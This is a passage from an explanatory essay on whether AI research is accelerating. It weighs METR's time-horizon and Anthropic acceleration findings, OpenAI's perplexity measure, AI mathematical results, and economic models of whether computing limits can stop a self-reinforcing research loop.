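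Better chips directly explain little of the growth in time horizons. Tadepalli cites an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of that growth, within a range of 31 to 71 percent, and that growth in computing accounts for the rest. If cheaper computation supplies about a quarter of the growth in computing, it directly accounts for roughly a seventh of the growth in time horizons. Its indirect share is larger, because many algorithms work well only at scale.

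The tasks behind these figures have answers that a computer can check, and progress on other work is less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's newer tests, in which models had to design evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

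Epoch AI likewise found acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers improve models in these fields through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This method works best when a program can check the answers.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the time-horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to their own models. He extrapolated from test scores that the best models in September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That length is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

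Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on other tests, so it may be too high. Real requests may also be vague or impossible, which would make the models look worse. But these problems can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so the fast doubling may not hold for ordinary research work.

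### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

This estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold increase in points per year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

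METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

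Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that Anthropic's released models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The case for a higher rate depends on models the company had not released. Nagy and colleagues had the same trouble telling a jump from a steady acceleration in the long records of computing.

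*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's thread that was still running after METR's report, offers a more specific explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the frontier did not become four times as fast. Since AI was too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

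METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning models, its pace of progress should settle at the new level, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, considers the second possibility and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a modern version of Yudkowsky's shrinking doubling times, but one rise in the rate of progress does not show that the acceleration is compounding. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Cotra reads METR's report as showing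 that the company had already met the threshold. Anthropic said it had done so in its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November 2026, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### OpenAI's record of prediction

OpenAI has published a different measure, which covers only the first stage of training. In this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

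log-perplexity = the average of −ln p.

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other AI techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He therefore wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure of progress.

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these scores are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the recent model.

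Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year at first and then by 14 percent a year. Because the percentage rate rose, this too is acceleration in the strict sense. Additional computing would not fully explain it, because the usual formulas predict that improvement should slow down.

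But the low starting rate makes the change look bigger. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining in those years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research all at once. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

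Measurement problems, including a small sample of code, may also have affected the slope. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the scores may not correct for this. He and gw still think the recent improvement in pretraining is real, and gw's explanation mostly changes how long one should expect the fast rate to last.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 were about equally good at prediction but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The sharp break in perplexity in 2026 also does not appear in two broader indexes of ability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports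 METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

AI results in mathematics provide evidence of new abilities without relying on any index. OpenAI reported that its model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). By this result, multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent only from 3 to about 2.37.

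Multiplying grids of numbers is also most of what AI chips do. But the theorem applies as the grids grow without limit, and methods of this kind are often slower than ordinary ones at the sizes real programs use. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. These results are far beyond anything AI could do in 2024, though they come from a field where a computer can check the answer.

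### Does research run out of computing power?

AI research needs people or programs to come up with ideas and chips to test them. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding automated researchers will soon stop helping. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. When σ is above one, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips.

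The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose labour has a weight of 55 percent and computing 45 percent, and the amount of computing stays fixed. Research then speeds up by these factors:

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.8 | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli summarises their estimates as ranging from fixed proportions to easy substitution, which covers nearly the whole table. The table's rows barely differ when labour only doubles, so early gains from AI assistants are weak evidence about whether a limit lies ahead.

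Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks METR's findings at Anthropic rule out the most pessimistic values of σ. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he reasons that more labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing. In the table, doubling the speed is impossible if σ is zero and takes 11 times the labour if σ is 0.5. He still thinks it plausible that shortages will appear later.

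His reasoning assumes that labour did most of the work. Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

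If computing is fixed, doubling the speed of progress requires 3.5 times as much labour. If computing grows in proportion to labour, doubling both is enough, and labour contributes only 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In that case, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. This does not contradict METR's finding about training computation, because computing for experiments is budgeted separately.

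Anthropic's code output gives some idea of how much labour AI has added. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding assistants had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. This was a personal view that some of Kwa's colleagues at METR reject. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour with fixed computing speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, so doubling the pace of progress would take considerably more labour, or more computing.

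In his October paper, Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing. He finds that AI would have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks would limit the pace of progress. The computation needed to run each automated researcher would also have to fall quickly enough, because a fixed stock of chips can run more of them only if each uses less.

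The second condition compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. His central figures, as continuously compounded rates, are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Doubling the total research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two needed to double the effort again. The ratio for taking over human tasks, 3.45, leaves a wider margin. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the uncertainty ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns against treating this as a probability, and his model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could be one of the biggest obstacles.

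The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Counting only the gains that do not depend on scale lowers the rate from 0.92 to 0.09 and the ratio to about 0.1, so the loop quickly dies out. Davidson thinks this is too pessimistic. He guesses that companies measure new algorithms every few months at roughly the scale they already use. A gain measured that way would still be available if computing stopped growing, whereas a comparison across 11 years also includes the effect of vastly larger training runs. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing their measurements.

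### Laboratories and factories

Outside AI, testing ideas usually takes more than computing power. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that speeding up the early stages of research moves the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking. These findings rest on the scientists' own impressions. A longer list of good ideas could still be useful if it helps scientists choose better experiments.

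Chip design is a more direct test of the research loop, and AI has started to contribute there. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip. It also made one step in training Gemini models 23 percent faster, but this reduced total training time by only 1 percent because that step was a small part of the work.

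AI has not yet visibly sped up chip manufacturing. TSMC's A14 process is still due in 2028, the date the company gave when it unveiled the process in 2025. At the latest rate METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about ten times in those three years. By comparison, A14 would make a chip that combines logic, memory and analog circuits about 20 percent denser than one made with TSMC's earlier N2 process.
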